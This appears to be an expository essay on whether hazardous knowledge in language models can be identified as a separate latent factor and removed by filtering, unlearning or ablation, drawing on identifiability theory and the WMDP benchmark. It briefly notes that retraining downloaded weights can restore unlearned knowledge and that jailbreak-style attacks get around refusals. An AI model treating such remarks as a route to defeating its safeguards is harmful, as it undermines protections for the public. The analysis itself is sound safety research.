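# Whether harmful capabilities can be identified as separable factors inside a model

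## What separating a harmful capability would mean

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns most of its abilities, useful and dangerous alike, during one long run of training on a very large body of text. Capability removal is the attempt to take out some of these abilities and leave the rest working. In the standard example, from biology, a developer wants a model that can help a student with cell metabolism or a laboratory with a vaccine, but cannot help anyone make a pathogen more dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, call this goal "capability shaping", which means reducing the abilities a developer does not want without harming the others.

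The idea of finding the part of a model that holds dangerous knowledge and removing it assumes that such a part exists. It also leaves open what "part" means. Statisticians have worked for decades on a general version of this problem, recovering hidden causes from data that mix them together, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

### Latent factors and the mixing function

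A latent factor is an unobserved variable that helps generate the data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate the idea with four measured signals that look like noise. Each is a different blend of the same four source signals, and under the right conditions a statistical method can recover the sources from the blends alone. The sources are the latent factors, written together as z, and the measurements are the observations, x. The mixing function f turns the factors into the observations, so x = f(z). In this example f only adds the sources up in different proportions, but in general it can be any function, including a nonlinear one.

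Text fits the same scheme. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats a piece of writing as the product of hidden concepts such as topic, tense and sentiment. A reader can name these concepts, but none has its own separate mark on the page. Changing a paragraph's tense changes words throughout it, and those words also carry the topic and sentiment.

A simplified model of the biology case treats a text as x = f(g, h), where the latent number g is the amount of general biology that goes into the text and h is the amount of hazardous know-how. A textbook chapter on the cell has a high g and an h near zero, while a protocol for making a virus spread more easily has a high g and a high h. A dangerous recipe copied out by someone who understands none of it would have a low g and a high h, though such texts are presumably rare. We can't read g or h directly from the text,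 because a word like "culture" or "titre" may be there because of either one. Real texts depend on far more than two numbers, and it is unsettled whether hazard is a separate factor or only a certain combination of harmless ones.

### Three places where the part might be

So far g and h belong to the process that wrote the texts. A model trained on those texts adds two more places to look.

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular input. The activations for the words "Paris is located in" differ from those for a line of poetry, though the weights are the same. The activations at one stage of processing, or layer, form a list, which is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the whole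 list is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

The hazardous factor h could be distinct in any of these places without being distinct in the others. Suppose a toy model has two neurons, a₁ = g + h and a₂ = g − h. Together they encode both factors exactly, but each neuron responds to both, so setting either one to zero makes it impossible to recover either factor. The factors are still separate as directions. Raising g moves the activations along (1, 1), raising h moves them along the perpendicular direction (1, −1), and half the difference between the neurons equals h. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions can leave every neuron responding to several unrelated things while the directions stay as separate as before. Real models seem to behave somewhat like this. Another survey, *Understanding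 AI from the Inside* (2026), notes that many features found along directions are considerably closer to having a single meaning than individual neurons are.

Directions can also overlap. A model may represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, and then the directions cannot all be perpendicular. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a small example with five features in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, reading either one gives 1.31 instead of 1 because of interference from the other. By the same arithmetic, erasing one direction completely would reduce the reading of each neighbour by about a tenth. If the hazardous direction is next to one for biology, erasing it would therefore also weaken the biology feature.

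Liu and colleagues argue that we should expect some blending of this sort. Under assumptions they consider mild, they show that the representations of a model trained to predict the next word are approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts, given the text. Concepts that were distinct in the text are therefore mixed in the activations. Recovering them requires a further assumption, because many ways of undoing the mixing fit equally well. Liu and colleagues assume that only a few concepts are active in any one text.

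Locating a fact in a model's activations is also an unreliable guide to which weights to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The method is to corrupt the subject of a prompt, copy the uncorrupted activations back in at a few neighbouring layers at a time, and see where the right answer returns. The study then rewrote each fact by editing the weights of a single layer, and repeated this for a range of layers. In most layers, the correlation between the tracing result and how well the edit worked was near zero, and at the layer where the editing method normally operates it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained almost 95% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and the tracing result added a tenth of a percentage point. *SoK* (2025),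 an overview of methods for removing knowledge, describes a later experiment in which changing randomly chosen regions of the weights removed knowledge just as effectively as changing the regions that localisation had picked out.

It is hard to tell whether these results mean that knowledge has no location in the weights or only that the methods for locating it are poor. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that nobody knows the true location of anything in an ordinary model, so checking one localisation method against another is circular. They therefore chose the location in advance. They divided invented people into six groups and trained a model on their personal details, letting each group's details change only its own randomly drawn 5% of the eligible weights. This is also an example of the reverse mismatch, because the experimenters made the six groups separate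 in the weights even though no latent factor in the text needs to tell one group from another.

A model's disposition to produce harmful output is distinct from the knowledge that output draws on. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set roughly 0.0005–0.001% of a model's weights to zero. The model then gave far fewer harmful answers, even under attacks designed to get around its refusals. It could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, and further training on harmful examples largely brought the answers back. The technique had impaired the disposition but left most of the underlying knowledge intact. When they tried it on factual knowledge as a control, it did not separate that knowledge from the rest of the model. The h in the running example is knowledge, so a result about dispositions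 does not automatically apply to it.

### Routes to removal

A developer can try to remove h in three main ways. Filtering removes hazardous texts, or parts of them, from the training data. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge or abilities. Ablation sets chosen weights, neurons or larger modules to zero, either to remove what depends on them or just to find out what does. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts data filtering and post-training techniques as the two current safeguards that act on the model itself. The others, such as monitoring and access control, act on how people use the model.

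Whichever route developers take, they have to specify what the model should lose and what it should keep, and in practice they do this with examples. The forget set represents what the method should erase, and the retain set represents what it should leave intact. Boglioni and colleagues say a good unlearning method should substantially change the model's answers to the forget set and to paraphrases of it that were not used in unlearning, leave answers to the retain set mostly unchanged, and cost less than training a new model. *ConceptGuard* (2026) builds its two sets from dual-use concepts, which have both beneficial and harmful uses. It puts harmful uses of a concept in the forget set and benign uses of the same concept in the retain set.

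Collateral damage is the loss of wanted abilities that comes with removing unwanted ones. Its extent should depend on how much the two share structure inside the network, which *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) calls entanglement. The paper distinguishes this from localisation, which concerns where in the weights the knowledge sits. Even knowledge that sits in a small, known set of weights can share all of them with something valuable.

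Removal can also fail by leaving too much behind. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that a model may rebuild a deleted ability, such as working out a chemical synthesis route, by recombining the benign knowledge it kept. In the example, part of h would then be computable from g, so no edit could remove all of h and leave g intact.

### WMDP, a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

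Nobody can measure h directly, and a public test that came close would itself be a hazard. The usual substitute is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. An early version had 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, describes the set as having 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

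Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. Green is ordinary science, such as what mitochondria do. Red is operational weapons knowledge, such as a recipe for smallpox. Yellow lies between them and includes expert virology and the techniques for reconstructing viruses. The WMDP questions cover only yellow knowledge. Li and colleagues chose material that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of something red, hoping that a model that lost the yellow knowledge would also lose the red. They found some evidence for this when they tested two models on 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning.

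A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails the questions probably lacks the knowledge that misuse would need, while a model that passes may still be unable to put the pieces together into a working plan. "Low" means close to 25%, the score for guessing. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering cut harmful capability by 33%, but accuracy fell only from 33.7% to 30.8%. The 33% is the share lost of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point margin above chance. A low score also describes only what the model can supply unaided. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on filtered data knew little of the biology in WMDP but could still use such information when someone placed it in the prompt.

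The usual check for collateral damage is MMLU, a general test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In Li and colleagues' first results, their unlearning method took Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The separation looks near-perfect on these overall scores, but although the model kept its college biology, it lost much of its introductory virology, which is green knowledge by their own scheme.

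The choice of retain set suggests why. Li and colleagues had assembled a retain set of harmless biology, but found that their method worked better when the retain and forget sets had little in common, so they used general encyclopaedia text instead. The forget set consisted of specialised biology papers. These papers differ from encyclopaedia articles in both h and g, and comparing the two sets does not show which difference the developer cares about. Li and colleagues acknowledge that with this retain set their method cannot determine exactly what to keep.

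### Why identifiability is the relevant theory

A better retain set would help, but the first question is whether the texts determine g and h at all. Any search procedure will return a direction or a set of weights, whether or not a right answer exists.

Hyvärinen and colleagues use a simulated coin to show how data can fail to single out a right answer. A computer draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is above zero. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, because the chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A million more tosses would give a more precise estimate of the ratio but no further information about μ. This limit comes from the set-up, so a better estimation method can't remove it.

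A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always give different distributions of observations. Formally, if P(x; θ₁) = P(x; θ₂) for every x, then θ₁ = θ₂. The working definition for latent factors is looser and requires only that all models that fit the observed distribution agree on the factors, up to stated ambiguities. Some ambiguities are harmless because, for example, if one analysis recovers h and another recovers 2h, deleting either removes the same factor.

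Mixing is the ambiguity that makes deletion unreliable. Suppose a second account explains the same texts equally well with factors g′ and h′ and its own mixing function f′, where h′ is mostly h with some g blended in. A developer who uses this account and deletes h′ loses some biology and leaves some hazard behind, and could not have detected the problem from the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that interpreting the estimated quantities of an unidentifiable model seems futile, and deleting one of them is hardly better justified. If f is a general nonlinear function and the texts are the only information available, such rival accounts always exist, even when the factors are statistically independent.

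Identifiability concerns factors in the process that generated the data. Applying an identifiability result to a model's activations takes further argument, and applying it to the weights takes more still. Even an identifiable factor can be hard to remove. Filtering the training data doesn't require finding anything inside a model, but someone has to decide which texts count as hazardous. That decision is a label, and it adds information about h that the texts alone don't provide.

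## Why data alone do not determine a model's underlying factors

Without labels, an analyst looking for g and h has only the texts. Identifiability theory is about whether an analyst who knew the exact distribution of texts, meaning how often each kind occurs, could recover the factors from it. This is nearly always possible if the mixing function f is linear, but not if f can be any smooth nonlinear function. In that case, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to construct wrong factors that fit the texts exactly as well as the right ones.

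### When two answers count as the same

The formal definition in Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, treats a model as a pair (f, p), where p is the distribution of the latent factors z. The analyst knows neither f nor p and considers some class of possible pairs. An example is the class in which f is smooth and invertible and the factors are statistically independent, so that knowing one factor gives no information about the others. The analyst also needs an equivalence relation, written ~, which is a rule for when two pairs count as the same answer. The class is identifiable up to ~ if, for any two pairs in it,

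f(z) and f′(z′) have the same distribution ⇒ (f, p) ~ (f′, p′).

Requiring two models to have exactly equal factors would be too strict, because the texts don't determine the order in which we list the factors or the scale on which we measure them. If g and h are independent, so are g³ and 2h, and we can change f to make up for the difference. Gresele and colleagues therefore count two models as the same when, for every observation, z′ᵢ = kᵢ(z_π(i)), where π is a reordering and each kᵢ is an invertible function of a single variable.

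Differences of this kind do not interfere with removal, just as the difference between h and 2h did not. The relation does rule out a recovered factor that depends on both g and h.

Identifiability in this sense is a property of the class of models under consideration. An extra assumption narrows that class and so leaves fewer alternative models, but the guarantee then holds only if the true model is still in the class.

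### Linear mixing

Independent component analysis (ICA), as Comon defined it in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (1994), searches for a linear transformation that makes the components of the data as statistically independent as possible. If the data x equal Az, where A is an invertible matrix and z contains independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian (distributed along a bell curve), then the factors are identifiable up to order and scale. In their 2023 review, Hyvärinen and colleagues trace this result to Comon and note that Darmois and Skitovich had already proved it in the 1950s.

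The textbook *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) illustrates why this works. Two independent factors, each spread evenly over the same range, fill a square when plotted against each other. Mixing them as x₁ = 5z₁ + 10z₂ and x₂ = 10z₁ + 2z₂ turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges point along (5, 10) and (10, 2), the columns of the mixing matrix. An analyst who sees only the parallelogram can therefore read the mixing off its edges.

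The usual first step is to rescale the mixtures so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variances. This turns the parallelogram back into a square, possibly tilted. The only remaining unknown is the angle of the tilt, which can be found from the square's corners. Two Gaussian factors would instead give a round cloud, whose density is proportional to exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2) and so depends only on the distance from the centre. The cloud looks the same at every tilt, so no amount of data can determine the angle.

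For smooth densities, the proof that Hyvärinen and colleagues give comes down to one equation when there are two factors. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the logarithms of the two densities, and suppose that rotating the factors by an angle θ produces another independent pair. The logarithm of the new pair's joint density must then be a function of one new variable plus a function of the other, so its mixed second derivative is zero:

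sin θ cos θ · [ℓ₁″(z₁) − ℓ₂″(z₂)] = 0 for all z₁ and z₂.

This condition holds if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the factors or flips their signs. For any other θ, ℓ₁″ and ℓ₂″ must both equal the same constant, so both factors must be Gaussian, because a density whose logarithm has a constant second derivative is Gaussian. If only one factor is Gaussian, θ must still be a multiple of 90 degrees, because ℓ″ for the other factor varies.

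### Nonlinear mixing

Once f can be nonlinear, independence is too easy to achieve. In 1951, Georges Darmois published a construction that turns any two continuous variables into independent ones. For example, height and weight are strongly related, but we can keep height as one component and use each person's weight percentile among people of exactly the same height as the other. At every height, those percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the new component is independent of height. It is written y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), where X₁ is height and X₂ is weight.

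The pair of independent factors this construction produces is not evidence about bodies, because starting from weight instead of height gives a different pair, and so does starting from any blend of the two. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed how to generate families of such solutions, and that there are always infinitely many unless the mixing functions are restricted. The assumption that makes the factors identifiable in the linear case does not help here. A nonlinear function can reshape any continuous distribution into any other, so the false factors can have exactly the same distributions as the true ones.

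Gresele and colleagues point out that the extracted components will be independent even if the true factors were not. Finding independent components in a body of text is therefore no evidence that independent factors produced it.

### A rival model, worked through

Darmois's construction produces alternative factors that may look nothing like the true ones. Another construction, which Gresele and colleagues call "rotated-Gaussian", starts from the true factors and mixes them by any chosen amount. It uses the rotational symmetry of Gaussian data, the same property that prevents linear ICA from separating Gaussian factors.

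Let h be a text's percentile for hazardous know-how, so that h = 0.90 means 90% of texts contain less of it, and let g be its percentile for general biology. Both h and g are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. We also assume that they are independent, which is unrealistic, but ICA relies on this assumption.

The scrambling takes three steps. The first converts each factor to a Gaussian score, the point at the same percentile on a standard bell curve. The second rotates the two scores, here by 45 degrees, so that scores a and b become (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. The third converts the rotated scores back into percentiles, which are the new coordinates u and v. If F is the cumulative distribution of each factor, Φ that of the standard bell curve and R the rotation, the whole map is F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ R ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F, read from right to left. For uniform factors, F changes nothing.

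The upper half of the table shows these steps for one text. The lower half starts with u set to its median and shows the calculation back to the true factors.

| Stage | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| True factors (h, g) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| As Gaussian scores | 1.28 | 0.00 |
| After rotation | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| New coordinates (u, v) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| u reset to its median | 0.50 | 0.82 |
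| As Gaussian scores | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| After rotating back | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| True factors (h, g) | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Across all texts, the Gaussian scores have a circularly symmetric distribution, so rotating them leaves that distribution unchanged. This means u and v are independent and uniform, like h and g. The rival's mixing function f′ undoes the three steps and then applies f, so it produces the same text from (u, v) as f does from (h, g). The two models therefore assign every text the same probability, and no amount of further text would provide evidence for one over the other.

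Suppose a developer has ended up with the rival and mistakes u for the hazardous factor. This mistake is easy to make because u's Gaussian score has a correlation of 0.71 with h's. The developer "deletes" u by fixing it at 0.50. Deleting the real h would have left this text at h = 0.50 and g = 0.50, but deleting u leaves it at h = 0.74 and g = 0.74. Most of the hazard remains, and the benign factor has changed too.

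Deleting u replaces both of a text's Gaussian scores with their average. A textbook chapter with h = 0.10 and g = 0.90 ends up with both at 0.50, so an edit meant to remove hazard has increased it. Deleting v instead doesn't help, because it takes the original example text to h = 0.74 and g = 0.26. Resetting both u and v removes all the hazard, but also all the information about biology. In this example, the texts determine the two factors as a pair but not individually.

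The choice of 45 degrees is arbitrary, since models with other rotations fit the texts equally well. With a rotation of 10 degrees, deleting u would leave the text at about h = 0.52 and g = 0.59, which a developer might well accept. With 80 degrees, h would stay at 0.89.

A rival set of factors can also match the true ones in some places and not in others. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two factors spread evenly over a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. Points inside a disc of radius 0.9 rotate about its centre, turning further the nearer they are to it, while points outside the disc do not move. At a distance of about 0.46 from the centre, the rotation reaches a right angle, so each new coordinate there follows the other factor instead of its own. An analyst who checked the new coordinates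 only against known cases outside the disc would find perfect agreement.

Ghosh and colleagues wrote their note because the twist contradicts a theorem in a 2021 paper by Wang and Jordan. Wang and Jordan later added an assumption to the theorem, but Ghosh and colleagues found it unclear what the assumption requires of the process that generates the data.

### The impossibility theorem and 12,000 models

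The machine-learning literature on disentangled representations, in which separate coordinates carry separate factors, developed partly separately from ICA. By the late 2010s, researchers claimed that several methods could find such representations in unlabelled images. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved an impossibility theorem for this field too, and then tested the methods.

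The theorem covers two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. For any such distribution, infinitely many invertible maps T from the factors' range to itself leave the distribution unchanged and have ∂Tᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for every i and j, so every new coordinate depends on every original factor. The proof follows the same three steps as the example above, but replaces the rotation with a reflection matrix that has no zero entries. In a model with a hundred factors, changing one new coordinate would change all hundred original factors.

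Suppose a method finds a representation that perfectly separates the factors z. The same data could equally have come from the factors T(z), which that representation completely entangles. Since the method uses only the data, it would return the same representation in either case, so it must fail to separate the true factors in at least one of them.

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that a theorem about all possible distributions might matter little for the data people actually have, so they also tested six methods experimentally. All six are based on the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from the list. Each method adds a different penalty meant to make the numbers separate the factors. They trained each method on seven sets of simple images with known factors, such as the shape and position of an object,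 using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which set the random choices made in training. This produced more than 12,000 models, which they scored with six measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A model with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting because it had a better seed. Some of the models were well disentangled, but they were hard to recognise without using the known factors. Locatello and colleagues tried quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the training objective, and found no reliable relation to disentanglement.

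The researchers also tested whether settings chosen on one data set, where labels were available, would work on another. On the original data set and measure, but with a new seed, the chosen settings matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. When both the data set and the measure changed, the figure fell to 54.9%, only slightly better than chance. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covered more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusions.

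The results may depend on the seed because many different solutions fit about equally well, but imperfect training could also explain the variation. These were also small image models with ten latent coordinates, very different from a language model. The failure of model selection probably generalizes better, because a developer who has trained several models, or extracted several sets of factors from one, must also choose among them without labels.

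### How far the result reaches

The argument assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, as Hyvärinen and colleagues stress. Observations that form a sequence can rule out some rivals. In the worked example, suppose that g and h vary along a sequence, independently of each other. The covariance between the Gaussian score of u at one point and that of v a few steps earlier is then half the difference between the autocorrelations of the two original scores. Autocorrelation measures how strongly a score resembles its own earlier values. If hazard varies faster than biology, this covariance isn't zero, and the analyst can reject the rival. The check doesn't help if they vary at the same rate. Text is a sequence, and documents also come with dates and sources, so language data contain information that the theorem doesn't take into account. That information may not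 be the kind needed to identify the factors, and the same is true of labels and paired examples.

Locatello and colleagues proved their theorem only for independent factors, and g and h are surely not independent in real text. But knowing how the factors depend on each other would not be enough to identify them. Gresele and colleagues note that, when the data are drawn independently, no fixed assumption about the factors' joint distribution secures identifiability if f is unrestricted. Locatello's theorem also requires the factors to have a density, which may be a more important limitation here. A hazardous factor that is exactly zero in most texts has no density, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

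The other large assumption is that f can be any smooth invertible function. Restricting f can restore identifiability in theory but may still fail in practice. Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, prove that factors are identifiable when their density has a sharp kink and f is smooth in a strong sense. In simulations with such factors, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 with the true ones when the factors' range was unbounded. When the range was bounded, the correlation was below 0.5, about as poor as for Gaussian factors, even though the theorem still held. Manring and Huang attribute this to their networks' ability to come arbitrarily close to the rotated-Gaussian map on a bounded range, even though the networks cannot reproduce it exactly.

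Their paper also includes a check that does not require knowing the true factors. They trained ten models on daily stock returns, each from a different seed, and compared the factors from each pair of models. The average correlation was 0.87 with the kinked distribution and 0.52 with a Gaussian one. Low agreement is a good sign that the factors are not determined, but high agreement is weaker evidence that they are, because ten models with the same built-in bias could all produce the same wrong factors.

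Real networks do have such preferences. Architecture and training make some functions easier to learn than others, and the true f might be among the easy ones. The rotated-Gaussian rival looks contrived, since its mixing function has to match the distribution of the factors exactly, and Gresele and colleagues propose a condition on f that excludes many rivals of this type. Ghosh and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, caution that excluding known counterexamples does not prove identifiability.

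The preference also has to suit the data. If the process that produced the texts used u and v, a network that favors simple solutions might learn u and v, and the texts would not show that a developer wanted h and g. Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised separation needs assumptions about both the models and the data, and ask researchers to state them explicitly.

### What behavioural tests can show

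Tests such as WMDP and MMLU measure only a model's outputs, and two models can give identical outputs while having different internal factors. Suppose two models compute their outputs in the same way from the sum g + h. Model A has one neuron equal to g and another equal to h, and adds them. Model B has neurons equal to (g + h)/√2 and (g − h)/√2, and multiplies the first by √2. The two models give the same answer to every possible prompt, so no benchmark can distinguish them, however long it is.

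The two models behave differently once someone edits them. Setting the h neuron to zero in model A leaves g, which is what the developer wants. In model B, setting the (g − h) neuron to zero changes nothing, and setting the other to zero removes everything, so neither edit leaves g on its own. Real networks have nonlinear steps that rule out some of these arrangements, but testing a network's outputs doesn't show which arrangement it has. A high score on hazardous questions is therefore evidence that the knowledge is present, but not that a separate component holds it.

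Testing after an edit is more informative, because models A and B then behave differently. But to detect a faulty edit, the developer needs questions already labelled hazardous or benign, and the distribution of texts did not supply those labels. The result also applies only to the kinds of question in the test. A rival like the one Ghosh and colleagues built, correct outside the disc and scrambled within it, could pass a test that did not cover the scrambled part.

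## When harmful knowledge is a component and when it is not

A label can supply information that the texts lack, but it can mark a harmful factor only if one exists. Even if a developer could recover every latent factor behind a body of text exactly, a harmful factor would be among them only if the process that produced the texts had one. Sometimes it does, but harm can also come from a combination of harmless factors or from what a person does with a model's answer. In those cases, the developer would have no harmful factor to delete.

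### Knowledge, skill, disposition and use

Suppose a model helps someone tamper with a hospital's infusion pumps. The "harmful capability" might be a piece of knowledge, such as the pumps' factory-set password, or a skill, such as finding flaws in unfamiliar code. It might also be the model's disposition to write attack code when asked, or the person's use of that code. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) informally defines a capability as a skill, the ability to perform a particular type of task.

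Knowledge is probably easier to isolate than skill. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes knowledge as typically localised, and capabilities as tending to be spread through a model's parameters because they arise from many pieces of knowledge in combination. This is a general argument rather than a measurement, and researchers have had trouble locating single facts, which suggests that "localised" is optimistic.

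A model's disposition can change while its knowledge stays, as happened when Orgad and colleagues pruned a model's weights. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) accordingly treats dangerous knowledge and toxic language as different targets for unlearning. Changing the disposition may be enough for a company that runs a model on its own servers. But if the weights can be downloaded, anyone who retrains the model can access the remaining knowledge.

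A harmful use may not correspond to anything inside the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who has a recipe for a toxic molecule but lacks one innocuous detail, such as how a single reaction works. If a chemistry student asked the same question in the same words, the model would compute the same activations for both people, so no neuron or direction could represent the difference between them.

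Users often reveal something about their purpose, and a model can respond to that. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that safety training takes such context into account, whereas unlearning does not. But this context comes only from the user, who can make it up.

### The argument for removability

The argument for removing a harmful capability by editing a model has four premises. Let H be the harmful knowledge and B the benign knowledge the developer wants to keep.

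1. There is a variable H that measures the hazard.
2. H can vary while B stays fixed.
3. The model represents H separately from B.
4. Deleting the model's representation of H removes the hazard for good and leaves everything that depends on B working.

The first two premises are about the subject matter and would be true or false even if nobody had trained a model, while the other two are about a particular model. Identifiability theorems assume the first premise, that a list of factors exists, and address whether the data determine that list. In the worked example with g and h, both factors existed by assumption.

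The second premise requires that H can be changed without changing B, so it is not enough for the two to be different. The area of a square is different from the length of its side, but changing one always changes the other. A hazard that is a function of B in this way does not satisfy the premise, however well the developer understands the model.

### Three test cases

An isolated specialist fact, like the pump's password, is the most favourable case. A harder case is a hazard that arises only when someone combines two benign pieces of knowledge. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a developer who wants a model that can't reason about tigers. The example defines a tiger as a big, striped cat, a cat as anything with a cat's ears, eyes and tail, and a zebra as big, striped and galloping. In the last case, a single skill has both benign and harmful uses.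 Someone who can find software flaws, for example, can repair them or attack through them.

The table lists some tasks and the knowledge or skill each one needs. The letters stand for how the pump works (p), its password (q), the features of a cat (a), being big and striped (b), and skill at finding flaws (s).

| Case | Task | Needs | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated fact | Explain the pump to a nurse | p | Yes |
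| Isolated fact | Change the pump's settings without permission | p, q | No |
| Combination | Recognise a cat | a | Yes |
| Combination | Recognise a zebra | b, galloping | Yes |
| Combination | Recognise a tiger | a, b | No |
| One skill | Find a flaw and repair it | s | Yes |
| One skill | Find a flaw and attack through it | s | No |

A factor is safe to delete if an unwanted task needs it and no wanted task does. Only q qualifies.

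The password meets the first two premises because it is arbitrary. Someone can know everything else about the pump and still not know the password. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to define "isolated" precisely. It represents what a model knows as a set of facts K and a set of rules R for drawing conclusions. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that follows from it under the rules. A fact k is isolated if it isn't in Ω(K∖{k}, R), meaning nobody could deduce it from the other facts.

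Many facts fail this test. One of Wu and colleagues' invented facts is that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. This follows from two other facts, that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, even though it looks like a single item. An isolated fact may still fail the third premise, because a model can store it in weights that it also uses for other things. That obstacle comes from the model rather than the fact, so a different model might not have it.

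In the tiger case, deleting *a* also stops the model recognising cats, and deleting *b* also stops it recognising zebras, so neither coordinate is the hazard. We could define a new variable *H* = *a* × *b*, which equals 1 only when the model has both pieces. This would satisfy the first premise but not the second, because *H* can't fall from 1 to 0 unless *a* or *b* does.

A model might still hold a ready-made concept of a tiger, separate from the other two. Deleting it would remove a shortcut, and the fourth premise would depend on whether the model could work out the answer again. If joining the two pieces takes a trick that the model can't find by itself, the trick is a third piece of knowledge, and it is as removable as the password because no wanted task needs it. A model that reasons better may be able to derive the trick from what it already knows, so the same hazard can be a component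 in a weak model but not in a strong one.

Real hazards probably include both kinds of knowledge. Bogen and colleagues note that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that removing all of high-school chemistry would be too broad. But knowing a molecule's formula is not enough to synthesize it, and some of the practical steps may require specialist facts that the course doesn't imply.

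In the software flaws example, even a perfect identifiability theorem would recover only s, up to a change of scale, because there is no other factor to find. Success at repair and success at attack both increase with s, so any edit that lowers one also lowers the other. Labelling more conversations as "attack" or "defence" might reveal differences in how people phrase their requests, but it can't split a single factor in two. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* adds that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to recognise and avoid similar ones in new settings, so the edit could reduce safety.

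Cybersecurity as a whole is unlikely to be this extreme. For example, staying hidden inside a network may draw on knowledge that repairing code does not. How much of the field is a single skill is an empirical question. Roland and colleagues, who propose a method for keeping capabilities separate, acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible with any method if the target overlaps substantially with what the developer wants to keep.

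### How much separation removal needs

Where a harmful factor does exist, a developer doesn't have to recover every factor individually. A hazard might consist of twenty facts, and someone who plans to delete all twenty doesn't need to tell them apart. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) defines a suitable goal, called block-identifiability. A method block-identifies a block of factors c if the block it recovers, ĉ, equals k(c) for some invertible function k. The recovered block then contains all the information in c and depends on nothing outside it, though the factors within it may be mixed together.

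The rotated coordinates u and v from the earlier example together meet this standard, but u alone doesn't block-identify h. Theorems that guarantee block-identifiability require something beyond the texts, such as pairs of observations known to share the block.

A correctly recovered block can still predict much about the factors outside it. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the method recovered the block almost perfectly whether or not the other factors depended on it. The recovered block accounted for about 7% of the variance in the other factors when they were independent of it, and 80% when they depended on it. Hazardous texts presumably contain more biology than average, so a correct hazard block would predict biology too, and a developer would be wrong to reject it for that reason.

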